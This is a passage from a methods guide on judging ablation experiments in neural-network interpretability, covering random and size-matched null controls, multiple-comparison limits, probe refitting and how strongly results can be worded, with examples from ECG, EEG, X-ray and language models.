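Suppose the true dependence has a variance of 9 across videos, and chance adds a variance of 2 to each of two batches. The covariance between the batches is 9, because their chance parts are unrelated. The variance of their average is 9 + 2/2 = 10, so the reliability is 9/10 = 0.9, and a tenth of the variance between videos is noise. The actual reliabilities were 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98 in three conditions, high enough to separate videos that depend on the ventricle from those that don't.

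A measurement can be reliable without measuring what the researcher thinks it measures. Black pixels are the same every time, so a black fill with a fixed control region would have a perfect reliability of 1, even if the network were reacting only to the blackness.

A confidence interval also has to account for which patients were sampled. One dataset used by Mishra and colleagues contained 173,630 ten-second windows from only 105 people. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole patients and report that resampling recordings instead would have made the interval about half as wide.

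### Metrics and controls

Before ablating anything, it is worth checking that the metric has room to fall. Huang found that GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of simple additions correctly and 99.5% of questions that required it to repeat a word. No ablation could lower its accuracy on addition, and an ablation could make it much less confident on repetition without changing an answer. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 for addition and −0.83 for repetition, so it could fall on both tasks.

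Selecting the regions with the largest drops and reporting those same drops overstates the regions' effects, because some of the drops were that large only by chance. Huang divided the repetition examples in half, chose the five attention heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured them again on the other. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third.

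| Heads ablated, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of 1,000 random sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The last row is the stricter control. Random heads come from all over the network, but four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where removing any head might do more damage.

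These heads could still be important for language in general rather than for repetition in particular. Their effect was 0.139 larger on repetition than on addition, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large. In a bigger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The evidence supports the claim that these heads affect repetition more than most heads do, but not that they are specialised for it.

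The ablation code also needs checking. The naive ablation that failed to isolate single heads came from an existing program, and nobody had noticed the error. Huang added automated tests to confirm that the ablation changes only the intended head and that switching the ablation off restores the original output. An equivalent test for an input region is to subtract the altered input from the original and confirm that the difference is zero outside the region.

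One random control is rarely enough. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), ablating 140 chosen channels of a network reduced its response to a visual illusion by 43.8%. Ablating 140 random channels reduced it by 4.7% on average, but across 500 random sets the effect ranged mostly from a 28% reduction to a 21% increase, so a single set could have given a misleading baseline. With images, it also helps to take the control from the same image, as in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, because some images are more sensitive to blurring than others.

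When a study tests many regions, the number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. In *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) zeroed 46 brain regions one at a time in networks that detect psychiatric and neurological disorders from EEG. The largest drop in AUC from a single region was 0.056, with a p-value of 0.003 based on 300 random sets of the same size. A Bonferroni correction for 46 tests requires a p-value of at most 0.05/46, or about 0.0011. The smallest p-value that 300 random sets normally allow is 1/301, or about 0.0033, so no region could have passed. At least 919 sets would be necessary. Wang and colleagues didn't correct for the number of regions, and they sensibly call their results a descriptive ranking. The rank correlation between the regions' AUC drops and their saliency was 0.31 for depression and 0.59 for Parkinson's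 disease, which is moderate agreement at best.

Even when ablating a region lowers performance clearly more than ablating random regions, some doubt remains about its causal importance. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), masking the areas that seemed relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than masking random areas did, for all but one combination of network and dataset. The paper still calls such tests "not conclusive" because of distribution shift. A random-area control rules out that explanation only if the mask is equally disruptive in both places.

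### Changes of equal size

Ablating two regions of the same area or duration can change the input by very different amounts. Flattening a QRS complex alters an ECG far more than flattening the quiet stretch between beats, so flattening a random segment of equal duration usually changes the signal less. The P wave is a low bump, so the large performance drop from flattening it is more impressive than the drop from flattening the QRS complex.

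*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares ablating a block with a control change of exactly the same size. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers built from blocks, each of which adds a list of numbers to a running total. Replacing a block's output with its average changes the total by some amount, such as (3, 0, −1). The control, called a size-matched null, changes the total by the same numbers in a different order, such as (−1, 3, 0). Reordering the numbers keeps the change equally large, and it enters at the same place in the model, but it no longer corresponds to anything the block computed.

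In the smallest model, ablating one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy on 50,000 photographs by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁸. Shuffled changes, which were the same size but meaningless, lowered accuracy slightly more, by 1.29 points on average. The usual standard would still rank this block as the most important. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the real and shuffled drops differed by only 0.016 points.

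The ablation caused the drop, but the drop seems to reflect how sensitive that point in the network is to any disturbance, and is only weak evidence of what the block contributes. The null can detect a block's contribution when there is one, since in another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. Ablating MambaVision's blocks individually also did little damage, which left little room for a difference between real and shuffled ablations.

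Ablating blocks in groups gave a different result. Ablating six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while applying shuffled versions of the same changes to those blocks lowered it by 7.8 points. The shuffling was the same for all blocks within each stage of the network, so that changes that had reinforced each other would still do so. The blocks' content therefore mattered a great deal, but this was only visible when they were ablated together.

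An estimate from a single shuffle can be misleading. For the first block of a third classifier, Swin-T, the estimated contribution of the block's content was 1.65 points with one shuffle but only 0.32 when averaged over ten.

A researcher could build a null for an input region by taking the difference between the fill and the original, shuffling it within the region and adding it back to the original. On an image this would produce speckle that the fill didn't have, so the null could be more disruptive than the ablation. Kousar and Zia ran a second null that reversed the signs of randomly chosen numbers without moving them. Their two nulls agreed, which makes the result more convincing.

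### Did the ablation remove its target?

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested a common way of ablating a network's internal activity, in which a researcher trains a probe, removes the direction it relies on, and measures the drop in performance. Jiang trained a fresh probe after the removal. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after in one network and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another, so the ablation had removed almost none of the information the probe was trained to detect.

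A network may store a number y twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first copy breaks a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. If the network uses the first copy, the deletion makes performance collapse even though the second copy remains. If it uses the second, performance doesn't change even though the network relies on y. Neither result shows whether the network could perform the task without y.

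Jiang then removed directions one at a time, up to a limit of 100, until new probes did no better than guessing. On two tasks that required small networks to keep track of a changing state, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the larger sets eliminated between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. On a third task, only 128 directions were available, and removing 100 at random eliminated up to 64% of the accuracy. Jiang therefore compared sets of 32 directions. For the transformer, removing the chosen set eliminated 83% and removing the random one about 4%.

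Linear probes detect only information stored in a linear form. In one training run, removing 23 directions was enough to make new probes fail, but the network lost no accuracy. It may not have needed the information at that layer, or it may have kept a copy that a linear probe can't detect.

The same check works on inputs. After painting chest drains out of X-rays, a researcher can train a new classifier to tell which patients originally had one. An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier found no trace of the drains. A higher AUC might come from a dressing that is still visible or from a smudge left by the image editor. The smudge is a problem in either case, but the dressing is a problem only if the researcher is asking whether the model under study uses signs of treatment, rather than the drain itself.

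People should also look at the edited images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, discard image pairs where the edit failed, changed something else or left conspicuous artefacts. They also discard cues whose removal has little effect on the output, which suits their aim of tracing influential cues through a network. Anyone estimating how often a region matters should keep those low-effect cues, since dropping them would inflate the estimate.

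Replacing the features at a cue's location can also fail to remove the cue's influence. Wang and Lu replaced these features with those from an image without the cue, one layer at a time. This reversed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little of it in late layers, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Ablating a patch of a late layer is therefore a poor substitute for removing that part of the image.

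Zeroing a region's signal can also leave information about the region in the input. Khajehnejad and colleagues deleted the tokens of the brain regions they ablated because a region with zero signal would still have produced a token containing the region's identity.

### Showing that a region makes no difference

A drop that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. To claim that a region makes no practical difference, a researcher should choose the largest acceptable drop and then show that the real drop is smaller. Mishra and colleagues set this limit in advance at an AUC drop of 0.02 and tested their network with fewer leads. The network passed with six randomly chosen leads in all five repetitions and with Lead II alone (AUC 0.968, compared with 0.978 for all 12 leads), but it failed with Lead I alone.

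Removing Lead II and keeping the other 11 leads lowered AUC by only 0.0016. This means the network doesn't need Lead II when it has the others, but it doesn't mean that Lead II is uninformative or that the network doesn't use it. The 12 leads share much of their information, and four of them are simple arithmetic combinations of Leads I and II.

The size of the test set also affects rankings. An earlier version of the analysis used 280 recordings, 17 of which showed atrial fibrillation, and ranked lead aVF above Lead II. With 64,529 recordings, Lead II ranked above aVF by a wide margin.

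### What the evidence allows a researcher to claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often describe one kind of evidence in the language of a stronger kind. Finding that a component's activity correlates with a behaviour supports a claim about association. If ablating the component changes the behaviour, that supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the tested inputs. It doesn't show that the component is the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for other inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that an intervention can succeed without confirming the proposed explanation of how the unmodified model works, because it may act through components that are normally dormant.

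The atrial fibrillation experiment supports the claim that flattening the P-wave interval lowered AUC by 0.268 on these recordings, about 20 times as much as flattening random intervals. Mishra and colleagues go further and conclude that the network uses the diagnostic criteria rather than an incidental correlate. That is plausible, but the network could be responding to the ripples, the missing P wave or the timing of the flat stretches, and only the first two are medical signs.

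In the table below, a drop or effect is large if it clearly exceeds the range of the matched controls. The model effect is a signed average over cases.

| Performance drop | Model effect | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The model uses what the region shows | A second realistic fill |
| Large | Large | The model reacts to the fill, or to any change of this size there | A closer matched control and a size-matched null |
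| Large | Small | Increases and decreases cancel out | The effect in each case, or the average squared change |
| Large | Small | Many scores lie close to the cut-off | AUC or log-probability |
| Large | Small | The two measures used different fills | Both measures from the same altered inputs |
| Small | Large | All scores moved together, so AUC stayed the same | Brier score, and average scores for sick and healthy patients |
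| Small | Large | New errors and corrected errors cancel out | Separate counts of each |
| Small | Large | The metric is at its floor or ceiling | Log-probability |
| Small | Small | Another region can take over | Joint ablation, or keeping only this region |
| Small | Small | The ablation left the information in place | A new classifier trained to recover it |
| Small | Small | The fill was nearly the same as the original | A fill with a clearly different value |
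| Small | Small | The model ignores the region | A larger test set, with a margin chosen in advance |

Until those tests are done, the wording should stay close to what the researcher changed and measured:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop, no control | "AUC fell by 0.27 when we set this region to zero" | "The model relies on what this region shows" |
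| Large drop, equally large in the controls | "The model is sensitive to changes of this kind" | "This region is especially important" |
| Large drop and large effect, above the controls with two realistic fills | "On these cases, the model's outputs and performance depend on what this region shows" | "This region causes the disease" |
| Large drop, small average effect | "Changing this region causes errors but hardly moves the average output" | "This region raises the model's estimate of risk" |
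| Small drop, large effect | "Changing this region moves the outputs but not the AUC" | "This region is unimportant to the model" |
| Small drop and small effect, region ablated alone | "Changing only this region had no detectable effect with this fill" | "The model doesn't use this region" |
| Drop below a margin chosen in advance, alone and in joint ablations, with removal confirmed | "On these cases, the model does about as well without this region" | "No model needs this region" |
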